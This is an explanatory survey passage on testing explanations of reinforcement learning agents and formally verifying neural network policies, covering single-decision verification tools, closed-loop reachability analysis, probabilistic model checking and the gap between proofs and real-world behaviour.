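Researchers have to test explanations on people, because a faithful explanation can fail to help its reader and an unfaithful one may be reassuring. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes an online experiment in which 70 participants watched an agent gather ingredients in a game and sometimes fail. The researchers randomly assigned 37 participants to receive explanations and 33 to receive none. They predicted that those with explanations would be better at recognising the causes of failures, more satisfied, more trusting and under less mental strain.

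If trust rises and accuracy does not, the explanations have made people more confident about an agent they understand no better. Higher trust is also a questionable goal, since some people who have just learned why an agent fails should trust it less. None of the four predictions concerns whether participants can say what the agent will do next, which passengers and pedestrians need to be able to do. With groups of this size, an experiment can reliably detect only large effects, of about two thirds of a standard deviation.

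*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) presents ASQ-IT, a tool that lets users ask questions about an agent driving on a simulated motorway and view clips of its behaviour. The first user study tests whether laypeople can understand how questions are posed in the tool, with a 15-cent bonus for each correct answer. Users need this ability for the tool to be useful, but having it does not mean they can predict how the agent will drive.

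### What an explanation can support

Saliency maps, Shapley values and probes can suggest why a policy acts as it does, but their explanations still need testing. If a Shapley analysis attributed the Nasdaq policy's choice of waiting time mostly to one of its 142 inputs, the exchange's engineers could test this by changing only that input in recorded market states and checking whether the policy chose a different waiting time. Until then, they could use the ranking only to decide which input to examine first.

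An intervention with a proper control can establish a cause within the range of situations tested. The permeable wall in CoinRun and the redirected routes in Sokoban both meet this standard. Such a finding applies to one frozen network. Nasdaq retrains its policy every week, so a cause found in one version would need to be tested again in the next. A cause found in several independently trained networks, as in the Sokoban work, probably comes from the design and training and is more likely to survive retraining.

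A small tree or program extracted from a network supports the strongest conclusions, because a solver can check it in every situation covered by a stated model of its surroundings. The resulting proof covers the system in use if engineers put the tree or program in control, but not if the network stays in control and the extracted version only describes it.

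## Proving properties of a single decision

Bastani and colleagues could prove that their repaired tree never loses at toy Pong because a tree is a short list of rules, which a solver can work through. A neural network is a much longer list of arithmetic steps, but over the past decade researchers have built tools that prove statements about networks directly. These tools perform *formal verification*, which means proving mathematically that a stated property holds for every input in a stated set. Testing cannot do this, because an engineer can try a braking policy at gaps of 40.0 and 40.1 metres, but infinitely many gaps lie between them. The most mature tools examine one decision at a time and do not model what the car and the lorry do next.

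### Stating the property

A property of one decision has three ingredients. The network $f$ turns an input into outputs, such as a score for each action. The set $X$ contains the inputs that the analyst cares about, and the set $Y$ contains the outputs that the analyst forbids. The property fails if

$$\exists\, x \in X \ \text{ such that } \ f(x) \in Y$$

and holds if there is no such $x$. Take the claim that at 40 metres and 20 metres per second, give or take the sensor error, the car never holds its speed. Here $X$ might contain every gap from 38 to 42 metres combined with every speed from 19 to 21 metres per second. $Y$ contains every set of scores in which "hold speed" does at least as well as both kinds of braking. Conventions differ, and a reader who mixes them up will read a verdict backwards: Landers and Doryab (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification*, use $Y$ for the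 outputs that are allowed.

A verification tool either proves the property, finds a counterexample (an input in $X$ that leads to a forbidden output) or runs out of time. A tool is *sound* if it never declares an unsafe policy safe, and *complete* if it always reaches a verdict given enough time.

### Searching for a counterexample

One route is to hand the whole question to a solver. Most networks alternate weighted sums with a simple function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero:

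$$\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$$

Weighted sums are linear, and solvers can handle thousands of linear equations and inequalities. A ReLU consists of two linear pieces, so a solver can guess whether each ReLU's input is positive or negative and solve the resulting linear problem. But a network with 300 ReLUs has $2^{300}$ combinations of guesses, or about $10^{90}$, which is too many to try one by one.

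Nobody knows a shortcut that works for every network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that the problem is NP-complete, which puts it in a large family of problems for which no fast general method is known. Their proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate a clause with members $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$:

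$$y = 1 - \text{ReLU}\bigl(1 - (q_1 + q_2 + q_3)\bigr)$$

If all three members are 0, the ReLU returns 1 and $y$ is 0. If any member is 1, the ReLU returns 0 and $y$ is 1. With $n$ clauses, the sum of the $y$ values reaches $n$ only if every clause is true. A tool that could always decide quickly whether a network's output can reach $n$ would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

This result concerns the worst case, and a network trained to brake for lorries was not built to encode a logic puzzle. Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' algorithm, starts from a candidate solution that may break some of the ReLU rules and repairs the violations one by one. It guesses whether a ReLU is active or inactive only after repairing it five times. Each guess narrows the possible values elsewhere in the network, and guesses for about a tenth of the ReLUs often settled all the others.

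### Bounding the output

Tools can also bound the network's outputs over all of $X$ instead of searching for a counterexample. Exact bounds are as hard to find as a counterexample, so tools compute an *over-approximation*, a set that contains every possible output and perhaps some impossible ones. If this set does not overlap $Y$, the property holds. If it lies inside $Y$, every input in $X$ breaks the property. If it partly overlaps $Y$, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may contain only outputs that the network never produces.

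A small example shows how this happens. Suppose that the margin by which the score for hard braking beats the best alternative depends on a single number $u$, which the network computes from the speed and the gap:

$$m(u) = \text{ReLU}(u) - \text{ReLU}(u - 0.2) + 0.15$$

The sensor error leaves $u$ anywhere between −0.1 and 0.5. The car certainly brakes hard if $m$ is positive over that whole range.

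The simplest method, interval arithmetic, finds the lowest and highest values of each term separately. The guaranteed margin is then the lowest value of ReLU(u), minus the highest value of ReLU(u − 0.2), plus 0.15.

| Range of u | ReLU(u) | ReLU(u − 0.2) | Guaranteed margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.3 | −0.15 |
| −0.1 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.2 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.3 | 0.05 |

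Over the full range, the guaranteed margin is −0.15, which neither proves nor disproves the property. This bound combines the value of ReLU(u) when $u$ is zero or less with the value of ReLU(u − 0.2) when $u$ is 0.5, but $u$ cannot be both at once. Landers and Doryab call intervals *non-relational* because they discard the connection between quantities that depend on the same input. Splitting the range at 0.2 restores enough of that connection to give both halves a positive guaranteed margin, so the property holds over the full range. The true minimum margin is 0.15, so even this proof understates the margin in the upper half.

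### Slanted bounds and repeated splitting

A better method keeps track of $u$ by enclosing each ReLU between two sloping lines. If the input $z$ of a ReLU lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $h$, then

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{h\,(z - l)}{h - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

This is a *linear relaxation*. In the example, the input of ReLU(u − 0.2) runs from −0.3 to 0.3, so the upper line is 0.5u + 0.05. The lower line for ReLU(u) is αu. Putting the two into the formula for the margin gives

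$$m(u) \;\ge\; \alpha u - (0.5u + 0.05) + 0.15 = (\alpha - 0.5)\,u + 0.10$$

With α = 0 the guarantee is −0.15, no better than with intervals. With α = 1 it is 0.05. With α = 0.5 the terms in $u$ cancel and the guarantee is 0.10 over the whole range, so choosing the right slope is enough to prove the property without any splitting.

A real network has thousands of such slopes. α,β-CROWN, the strongest tool of recent years, finds good values by gradient ascent, adjusting the slopes a little at a time in the direction that raises the guaranteed bound. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a poor search can only make the bound looser.

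When the best slopes are not enough to decide whether the property holds, the tool uses *branch and bound*. It splits the problem into parts, either by dividing the range of inputs or by treating a ReLU's positive and negative cases separately. It bounds each part, drops the parts it has proved and splits the rest again, until it has proved every part or found a counterexample. The β in the name stands for extra variables that carry the conditions created by a split, such as "u is at least 0.2", into the bounds of every layer. Much of the speed comes from using graphics processors to bound many parts at once.

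The annual competition for these tools gives an idea of how much these techniques add. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 3,373 problems in the main track. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, looks for counterexamples and computes slanted bounds but never splits. It proved 544 properties, against 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. The two were much closer on counterexamples, finding 1,007 and 1,182 respectively. SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor, so splitting may not explain the whole gap, but finding a violation is clearly easier than proving there is none.

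### Aircraft collision avoidance

The standard test case for this field is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers precomputed the best advice for each situation in a table of more than two gigabytes, which was a lot for certified aircraft computers. They then explored replacing the table with 45 small networks totalling less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. Although the networks imitate the table instead of learning by trial and error, they have the same form as a learned policy.

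Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues argued that no number of simulations could rule out bad advice from a continuous network, and wrote ten properties to prove instead. Two of these require that the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead, under stated conditions. Reluplex proved both properties on all 42 networks to which they applied, using about eight hours of computing time for one and three and a half for the other.

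Other properties were harder to verify. One requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed threshold when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this for 41 networks, taking more than four and a half days in total, and ran out of time on the other four. It also found an input on which one network's advice was inconsistent with the original table, confirming a discrepancy that had appeared in simulation. The plan was to retrain that network.

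The most instructive failure was of a property requiring that "clear of conflict" never be the *worst* option when the other aircraft is far away and slow. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks for which there was a verdict. The behaviour was later judged acceptable, because the property had not allowed for the networks' strong bias towards repeating their previous advice. A network that has just advised a turn may go on preferring turns for a while.

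The annual competition still uses these ten properties and checks the first four on all 45 networks, for a total of 186 problems. In 2026, nine years after Reluplex, three tools solved all of them within a limit of 116 seconds per problem, proving the property in 139 and finding counterexamples in the other 47. Better hardware accounts for only some of the progress, since nnenum, which used no graphics processor, solved 183, with one wrong answer.

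### Can the verifier be wrong?

An analyst can check a counterexample by running the network on it once, but a proof of safety has no such quick check, so accepting one means trusting the tool. Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic for speed, and although it monitored the accumulated rounding error, Katz and colleagues did not claim that its results were strictly sound.

Rounding remains a problem because most proofs assume exact arithmetic, while the computer in a car or an aircraft rounds at every step. In earlier competitions the organisers allowed a small tolerance when they checked counterexamples, so two contradictory answers could in principle both count as correct. In 2026 they required the input of a counterexample to lie exactly within $X$. If the output violated the property only when a tolerance of 0.0001 was allowed, the tool still earned its points, but the organisers did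 not count the result against a tool that had reported a proof. An engineer can allow for rounding by asking for a proof with a margin well above the rounding error.

Tools also have ordinary bugs. The 2026 competition results list 955 wrong or incomplete answers from Agate, a new, unfinished tool with a last-minute fault in its counterexample files, 94 from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN. The organisers usually do not know the right answer and find errors mainly when tools disagree. They therefore include some problems with planted counterexamples that are hard to find, and others that use the 3-SAT construction, so the answers are known in advance. In the longer term, the competition aims to have tools produce proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, running two unrelated tools on the same property is a simple precaution.

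The runner-up in 2026 was Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University wrote in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code. It solved 3,108 problems, compared with 3,164 for the winner, α,β-CROWN, and it does not appear on the list of wrong answers. α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, against six other tools, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

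Many of the competition's problems concern image classifiers, so its ranking is only indirect evidence about policies. Marzari and colleagues compared tools on small reinforcement learning policies, asking whether sensor noise could change the chosen action. The tasks included balancing a pole, landing a simulated spacecraft and joining another aircraft in formation. Many tools performed similarly on an ACAS Xu property, but on the learned policies, those that propagate bounds outperformed the exact solvers by a margin that grew with the number of properties. α,β-CROWN and the toolkit ModelVerification.jl scaled best. Marzari and colleagues still recommend solvers for debugging, where the engineer wants a concrete failure to examine.

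### Mapping the unsafe inputs

A single counterexample leaves an engineer wondering how bad the problem is. The policy might fail at one freak combination of speed and gap or across half of $X$. Some tools therefore compute the whole set of failures:

$$\Gamma = \{\, x \in X : f(x) \in Y \,\}$$

This is harder still, because it amounts to counting solutions where the earlier question was only whether one exists. Exact methods cut $X$ into pieces until the network is linear on each, and the pieces multiply until they exhaust the computer's memory. Approximate methods settle for part of the map. Marzari and colleagues give figures for VCAS, an aircraft benchmark in which the advice is to climb or descend, and for the formation-flying task:

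| Method | Task | Share of unsafe region found | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | VCAS | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| PREMAP | VCAS | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| ε-ProVe | VCAS | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| RF-ProVe | VCAS | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| PREMAP | Formation flying | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| ε-ProVe | Formation flying | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| RF-ProVe | Formation flying | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

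This cuts the computation from an hour and three quarters to seconds, but the resulting map misses about a tenth of the unsafe region. The omission matters little if an engineer is using the map to collect more training data from places where the policy fails. It matters much more if the car must switch to a backup controller whenever it enters the unsafe region, because about one unsafe input in ten would look safe. That use needs an over-approximation, a map that contains every unsafe input and some harmless ones. Tools for computing such maps exist, but they scale poorly to large policies.

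### Comparing a policy with itself

All the properties so far require somebody to know which action is wrong. Often nobody does, but engineers still know how the action ought to *change*. If the gap to the lorry shrinks and nothing else changes, the car should not brake less. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, turned such expectations into properties that existing tools can check. They feed two copies of one policy π with related inputs, $x$ and $x + s$, and compare the actions. Their robustness property, for instance, requires that a small disturbance never moves the action by $d$ steps or more:

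$$\bigl|\pi(x+s) - \pi(x)\bigr| < d \quad \text{for all } x \in X \text{ and all } |s_i| \le \varepsilon$$

The policy picks the action with the highest score, and solvers handle that choice badly when the input can range widely. The program diffRL therefore lists every pair of actions that would break the rule and checks, for each pair, whether any input can produce it. For example, the video-streaming policy Pensieve chooses among six levels of picture quality. If faster downloads must never lower the quality by three levels or more, diffRL has only six pairs to check.

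Zangooei and colleagues tried this on three network-control policies, one of which divides radio capacity among groups of mobile users. For one version of that policy, the solver proved 208 of 210 forbidden pairs impossible and found counterexamples for the other two. In the study's most alarming counterexample, changes of at most 0.001 in inputs that range from 0 to 1 raised the allocation from 3 blocks of capacity to 29, out of about 30. This happened under light load, which seems to have been rare in training.

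The results also depend heavily on the choice of $X$. For Aurora, a policy that sets the speed at which a computer sends data, all three tools proved all three properties when each input stayed within the middle 70 per cent of its range. Over the full range, one tool found counterexamples to every property, and the other two ran out of time after ten minutes. Because Aurora has nine inputs, the middle 70 per cent of each makes up only about 4 per cent of the possible combinations ($0.7^9$). Some combinations at the edges may never occur in practice, so an engineer would have to judge which counterexamples are real dangers.

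A version of Pensieve with about 27,000 parameters earned nearly the same reward as one with 103,000, and the verification tools left about 45 per cent fewer questions about it unanswered. Some properties that held partway through training failed after further training, so a proof has to be repeated after every retraining.

### Who writes X and Y

People have to write the properties, and a proof is only as useful as the property it proves. A policy that always brakes hard satisfies every rule against holding speed. Any policy that never changes its action, including this one, also satisfies every property that Zangooei and colleagues defined. They suggest finding candidate properties automatically, by searching recorded data for inputs that consistently push a policy's action in one direction. That would save experts' time, but it would risk judging the policy against its own existing behaviour.

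For a small network with five meaningful inputs, writing $X$ and $Y$ is manageable. For a network that reads camera images it is close to impossible, because nobody can write "there is a pedestrian in the picture" as a list of inequalities on pixels. Researchers usually fall back on a *noise box*, which contains every input that can be made by changing each number in one recorded input by a small amount. This suits a radar that misreads a gap by half a metre, but not a camera system that mistakes a white lorry for the sky. The input resulting from that mistake may report an empty road and lie far outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

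Some of the competition's problems use more realistic errors. One set, MetaRoom, tests whether a classifier still recognises an object after the camera has moved, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Another uses a generator, a network trained to produce camera images of a vehicle at a chosen distance. The set $X$ then consists of distances and a few numbers that control the surroundings, and the tool checks the generator and the image-reading network as a single network. The inputs are therefore plausible scenes instead of meaningless pixel noise. However, the guarantee covers only images that the generator can produce, so if its training data contained no fog, the proof does not cover fog.

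### Memory, attention and size

For a policy with memory, such as the one RBC describes for its trading system, the analyst must consider every memory state, or summary of earlier steps, that a real history could produce. Nobody has a good way to describe that set. Over-approximations include memory states that no sequence of events could create, which leads to false alarms or bounds too loose to be useful. Many tools avoid this problem by checking a fixed, short sequence of steps.

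Transformers, the design behind modern language models and the robot models that follow written instructions, are hard to verify for a different reason. They multiply computed quantities together and use functions that do not break down into a few linear pieces, so the ReLU case split no longer works. α,β-CROWN can handle such functions, but the scale is still modest. The competition's image transformers have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and they classify only about 60 per cent of ordinary images correctly. The task is to prove that changing each pixel's brightness by 1/255 does not alter the answer.

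The difficulty of a problem depends on how many ReLUs could be either active or inactive within $X$, and this number grows with the size of the network and the range of situations the analyst wants to cover. Parameter count alone is a poor guide. The largest network in the 2026 competition has 138 million parameters, but some of the questions about it concern a change to a single pixel, which leaves most ReLUs in a known state. Even for image classifiers trained specifically to be easy to verify, α,β-CROWN could not settle 5 per cent of 60,000 questions within 1,000 seconds. Methods that estimate the probability of a forbidden action scale further, but they do not give a guarantee for every input. For a driverless car, proofs about single decisions are therefore realistic today for a small component that receives a speed and a gap, but not for the network that works out the gap from the camera.

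## Proving properties of behaviour over time

Suppose a verification tool has correctly proved that a driving policy brakes at 6 metres per second squared whenever the obstacle ahead is 30 metres away or less. A car using this policy approaches a stalled lorry at 20 metres per second and begins to brake 30 metres away. It needs $20^2/(2 \times 6) \approx 33.3$ metres to stop, so it hits the lorry at about 6.3 metres per second (23 km/h), even though every decision had the proved property.

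The crash can be worse if the policy acts only once a second. At a gap of just over 30 metres, the property allows the car to hold its speed, and only about 10 metres remain by the next decision. The car then brakes, as the property requires, but still hits the lorry at nearly 17 metres per second. To rule out such crashes, an analyst has to analyse how the policy and a model of the car interact over time.

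### Requirements that cover a whole journey

Analysts often write such requirements in *temporal logic*, which adds "always" (□), "eventually" (◇) and "until" to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". A basic requirement for the car is

$$\Box\,\neg\text{collision} \;\wedge\; \Diamond\,\text{arrived}$$

A car that stayed parked would satisfy the first half of the requirement but not the second. Signal temporal logic extends temporal logic with thresholds and time windows, as in "for the next 5 seconds, the gap stays above 10 metres". It also measures the margin by which a requirement holds. If the smallest gap in those 5 seconds is 12 metres, the margin is 2 metres.

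Requirements can be much more complex. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must keep returning to two offices, stay out of the conference room while people are using it, and visit the break room at least once. To prove that a policy meets such requirements, analysts usually replace the continuous world with a finite list of states, which grows very quickly as they add detail. Much of the recent work on learned robot policies therefore considers only the simpler *reach-avoid* requirements, under which the system must reach a goal region and stay out of an unsafe one.

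### Following every journey at once

*Reachability analysis* computes everywhere the closed loop can go. The analyst chooses a set $X_0$ of starting states, such as every gap from 60 to 70 metres combined with every speed from 19 to 21 metres per second. A model $f$ gives the next state from the current state and the policy's action $\pi(x)$. Step by step, the tool computes a set that contains every state the car could reach from the previous set:

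$$\widehat X_{t+1} \supseteq \{\, f(x, \pi(x)) : x \in \widehat X_t \,\}$$

The tools for verifying single decisions can also verify behaviour over time. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains that an engineer can treat the policy and the model as one long calculation and bound its result. If none of the computed sets contains a crash, no journey from $X_0$ ends in one during the period covered. If any set does contain a crash, the result is inconclusive, because each set is an over-approximation.

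The method in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) bounds the actions the policy can choose at the start of each interval, then encloses all the motion that can follow while the system holds the chosen action. Sets of reachable states computed only at whole seconds would miss a collision between those times.

The main difficulty is that errors compound from one time step to the next. Suppose a car approaches slow traffic at 19 to 21 metres per second, and each second the policy removes half of the car's excess speed over 10 metres per second. The width of the true range of speeds halves every second. A simple tool, however, bounds the speed (19 to 21) and the reduction (4.5 to 5.5) separately, then subtracts the largest reduction from the lowest speed to get 13.5. That combination cannot occur, because the policy makes its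 largest reduction only at the highest speed. The next step starts from a range that is already too wide and widens it further.

| Time | True speeds (m/s) | One range | Starting range split in four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 19–21 | 19–21 | 19–21 |
| 1 s | 14.5–15.5 | 13.5–16.5 | 14.3–15.8 |
| 2 s | 12.3–12.8 | 10.3–14.8 | 11.8–13.3 |
| 3 s | 11.1–11.4 | 7.9–14.6 | 10.3–12.2 |

The single range does not show whether the speed will be below 13 metres per second after three seconds. Splitting the starting range into four pieces, following each separately and combining the results, as in the last column, proves that it will. Each piece still grows by half every second, so a longer journey needs more pieces. The number of pieces also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in the state, so splitting each of six dimensions into four gives 4,096 pieces.

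Sloping bounds do better, as they do for single decisions, because they keep the link between the speed and the action. In this example, the new speed is half the old one plus 5, and a tool that carries this formula forward gets the exact answer without splitting. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) applies the idea to nonlinear systems by carrying sloping bounds across many time steps. Its tool can also split the states halfway through a journey. In two benchmarks, this gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times tighter than splitting only the starting set into the same number of pieces.

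Akinwande and colleagues report each set as an upright box, which fits badly when the set turns. For example, a square turned by 45 degrees needs a box with twice its area. This *wrapping effect* probably explains why CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich that uses more flexible shapes, was faster on their simulated vehicles that steer.

Analysts can also work backwards from a crash to find every state that could lead to it. For a car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared, these are the states in which the gap in metres is smaller than the square of the speed in metres per second, divided by 12. Hamilton-Jacobi analysis computes such sets by treating disturbances as an opponent who tries to cause the crash. The traditional method computes a value at every point on a grid, and a grid with 100 points in each of six dimensions has a trillion points. Manganaris and colleagues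 describe neural networks that approximate these sets instead, but the approximations also need checking.

### What the tools have proved

An annual competition shows what is feasible. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe how four tools performed on 12 simulated systems under neural network control. The following four illustrate the range:

| Task | Numbers in the state | Period covered | Decisions | Result |
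|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following one that brakes | 6 | 5 s | 50 | Proved by all four tools in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle | 4 | 6 s | 30 | Proved by two tools, in 135 s and 412 s |
| Quadrotor reaching a set height | 12 | 5 s | 50 | Proved by two tools, in 33 s and 3,466 s |
| Spacecraft docking below a speed limit | 4 | 40 s | 40 | Unsolved |

The car's network learned to imitate a conventional controller. The car must keep a gap of at least 10 metres plus the distance it travels in 1.4 seconds while the car in front slows down. The proof covers one braking manoeuvre from a narrow range of starting conditions, with the car's own speed between 30 and 30.2 metres per second. Other speeds and manoeuvres would need separate proofs.

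The docking policy, trained with reinforcement learning, has a speed limit that rises with the distance to the other spacecraft. Simulated runs looked stable, but the set of reachable states that CORA computed grew uncontrollably. JuliaReach, another of the tools, succeeded only when its team halved the range of starting speeds. Sasaki and colleagues blame the curved speed limit, which is harder to check than a fixed one.

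The way a policy is trained can make its properties much easier to prove. The obstacle task has a second policy, trained on whole sets of states instead of individual points. CORA proved this policy's property in 2.3 seconds, compared with 412 seconds for the ordinary policy, and a third and a fourth tool could prove it as well.

*POLAR* (2021) introduced a method that took 1,271 seconds to follow a 12-state quadrotor for 50 decisions, while two rival methods needed hours for the first few. Yet JuliaReach can still prove the 2026 competition's quadrotor property only if its team shrinks each starting range to a hundredth of the original width. None of the competition's networks has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers.

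According to Manganaris and colleagues, proofs that propagate sets have succeeded mostly on simulated quadrotors, simplified cars and point masses. They mention one method applied to a real system moving among people, but it gives probabilities instead of certainties. No proof of this kind covers a complete driverless car.

### Calculating the probability of a crash

Reachability analysis treats a once-in-a-century gust of wind like an everyday one, since either can push the car into an unsafe state. Where some risk is unavoidable, an engineer needs to know how likely the crash is. *Probabilistic model checking* calculates this. The analyst describes the surroundings as a *Markov decision process*: a finite list of states, the actions available in each, and the probability of every next state after every action. Once a policy chooses the actions, the result is a *Markov chain*, in which only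 probabilities remain. If the policy picks action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi(a \mid s)$, the chain moves to state $s'$ with probability

$$P_\pi(s' \mid s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a)$$

Take a chain with three states: normal, close and crashed. In each step, a car in normal driving comes too close to the vehicle in front with probability 0.01. When it is close, it brakes, which returns it to normal with probability 0.999 and ends in a crash with probability 0.001. The requirement is that the probability of a crash within 100 steps is below 0.001:

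$$P_{<0.001}\bigl(\Diamond_{\le 100}\ \text{crashed}\bigr)$$

Let $n_k$ and $c_k$ be the probabilities of crashing within $k$ steps from normal and from close. Both are 0 for $k = 0$, and then

$$n_k = 0.99\,n_{k-1} + 0.01\,c_{k-1}, \qquad c_k = 0.999\,n_{k-1} + 0.001$$

The values for normal driving begin 0, 0.00001, 0.00002 and reach 0.00098 at step 100, so the requirement holds narrowly.

Now suppose the policy is *stochastic*, meaning it picks its actions at random with learned probabilities. When close, it brakes 99 times in 100 and otherwise holds its speed. Holding speed causes a crash with probability 0.05. The probability of a crash in each close encounter rises to 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.00149. Over 100 steps, the probability of a crash is about 0.0015, so the policy fails the requirement. An analyst who checked only the most probable action would have approved it.

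Gross and Spieker (2024) address this problem in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*. Their program starts from an initial state, queries the network for its action probabilities, and adds every action with a probability above zero and every state that can follow. It repeats this until no new states appear, then passes the resulting chain to Storm, which does the calculation. They compared this with an older method that follows only the most likely action. The tests used simplified games in which a chicken crosses a road (Freeway), an agent dodges two obstacles (Avoidance) and a player climbs a wall while objects fall (Crazy Climber).

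| Probability of | States, likeliest action only | Result | Time | States, all actions | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing safely in Freeway | 123 | 0.70 | 2.5 s | 496 | 0.70 | 11 s |
| Collision within 100 steps in Avoidance | 625 | 0.84 | 1.5 s | 15,625 | 0.84 | 1,325 s |
| Any collision in Crazy Climber | 8,192 | 0 | 146 s | 40,960 | 1 | 1,313 s |

In Crazy Climber, the policy's most likely actions never lead to a collision, but the policy as played, which sometimes takes other actions, is certain to have one. The property checked had no time limit, and in an endless game a small chance of a bad move at every step can add up to certainty. The collision probability of 1 therefore does not show how soon the collision happens. Adding a time limit like the one in Avoidance would show this.

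The number of states matters much more than the size of the network, because the program only queries the network. Avoidance has 15,625 states, which matches the number of ways to place three objects on 25 squares, so one more obstacle would raise the total to about 390,000. The method also requires discrete states and actions, whereas a car's speed varies continuously.

*Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) explains that Storm does the calculation on the whole chain, with only a small numerical error. A simulation would need about 100,000 runs to estimate a probability of 0.001 to within roughly 10 per cent. Storm can also compute the best result that any policy could achieve, and the paper compares policies written by language models with that result. An engineer can use the same comparison to tell whether a policy fails because it is bad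 or because the task is impossible.

### Hidden information and other agents

A policy rarely observes the whole state. If it has no memory, the analyst can still build the chain over the true states by working out what the policy would observe in each state and which action it would then take. *COOL-MC* (2026) builds its chain this way for a policy that schedules the maintenance of a network of bridges. The analyst still has to model the sensors. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) addresses controllers that act on uncertain estimates of the state.

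Policies with memory are harder to analyse, as they are for single decisions. A closed-loop analysis can, in principle, start with a blank memory and compute its possible contents alongside the car's position and speed. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) studies closed loops with memory. But each number in the memory adds a dimension, so a memory of 64 numbers turns a four-dimensional problem into a 68-dimensional one.

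Adding agents multiplies the number of states in the same way. The system of learned speed limits near Nashville has 67 gantries. If each gantry had only ten possible traffic conditions, the whole road would have $10^{67}$. Marzari and colleagues suggest checking each agent in a cooperating team separately, but leave open when this is enough to show that the whole team is safe. For example, cars that each keep a safe distance might still block a junction.

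Another option is to use contracts. A contract could guarantee that a car never hits the one in front as long as that car brakes no harder than 8 metres per second squared. The car in front would have a matching guarantee, so the analyst could check each car separately. Manganaris and colleagues report that nobody has yet applied such contracts to learned policies at the scale that practical robots need.

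### The proof is about a model

The main objection to all these methods is that they prove properties of equations, while the policy acts on a real road. Small modelling choices can reverse the result. In the 2026 competition, three tools proved that a network keeps a simulated pendulum within a set range of angles, assuming that the network updates its action every 0.05 seconds and holds it in between. The fourth tool, immrax, assumed continuous updates and found a violation. Akinwande and colleagues approximated the motion in steps of 0.05 seconds and also found that the property fails.

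Whether a system is provably safe can also depend on assumptions about people. In another benchmark, neural networks advise a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. For one starting rate of descent, the advice is provably safe if the pilot responds with the middle acceleration of the permitted range, but a near collision occurs if the pilot responds with the worst acceleration in that range.

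*Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) compares proofs about a small racing car with the car's behaviour in reality. Reinforcement learning was used to train networks that steer the car through corridors from laser measurements of the distance to the walls. For seven of twelve networks, the verification tool Verisig proved that the car stays at least 30 centimetres from the walls for seven seconds. Although the networks used only 21 of the sensor's 1,081 beams, verifying each piece of the range of starting positions took more than an hour on average. Most of that time was spent on the model of the car and its sensor, and only about a tenth on the network.

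The researchers then drove the real car ten times with each network. When they covered most reflective surfaces, the seven verified networks avoided the walls in 64 of 70 runs. With the surfaces uncovered, the networks avoided the walls in 47 of 70 runs, and one verified network crashed every time. Some of the sensor's beams had bounced away, so it detected open space where there was a wall. The model did not account for this error.

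Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification correlates strongly with safe driving when the model fits the environment. Their results support this only weakly, because the five networks without a proof did almost as well as the verified ones in the covered corridor, with 45 safe runs out of 50. Verisig had run out of time or crashed on those five, so the missing proofs were not evidence that the networks were unsafe.

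One reply to the objection is to include the error in the model. If the brakes can slow the car at between 5 and 7 metres per second squared, the car needs between 29 and 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. A proof that allows for 40 metres covers every road where braking falls in that range, but not icy roads, where braking is weaker. A wider range covers more roads, but it makes the computed sets grow faster, and if the range is too wide the proof fails. Benchmarks often include only tiny disturbances, such as an acceleration error of at most 0.0001 for one simulated car.

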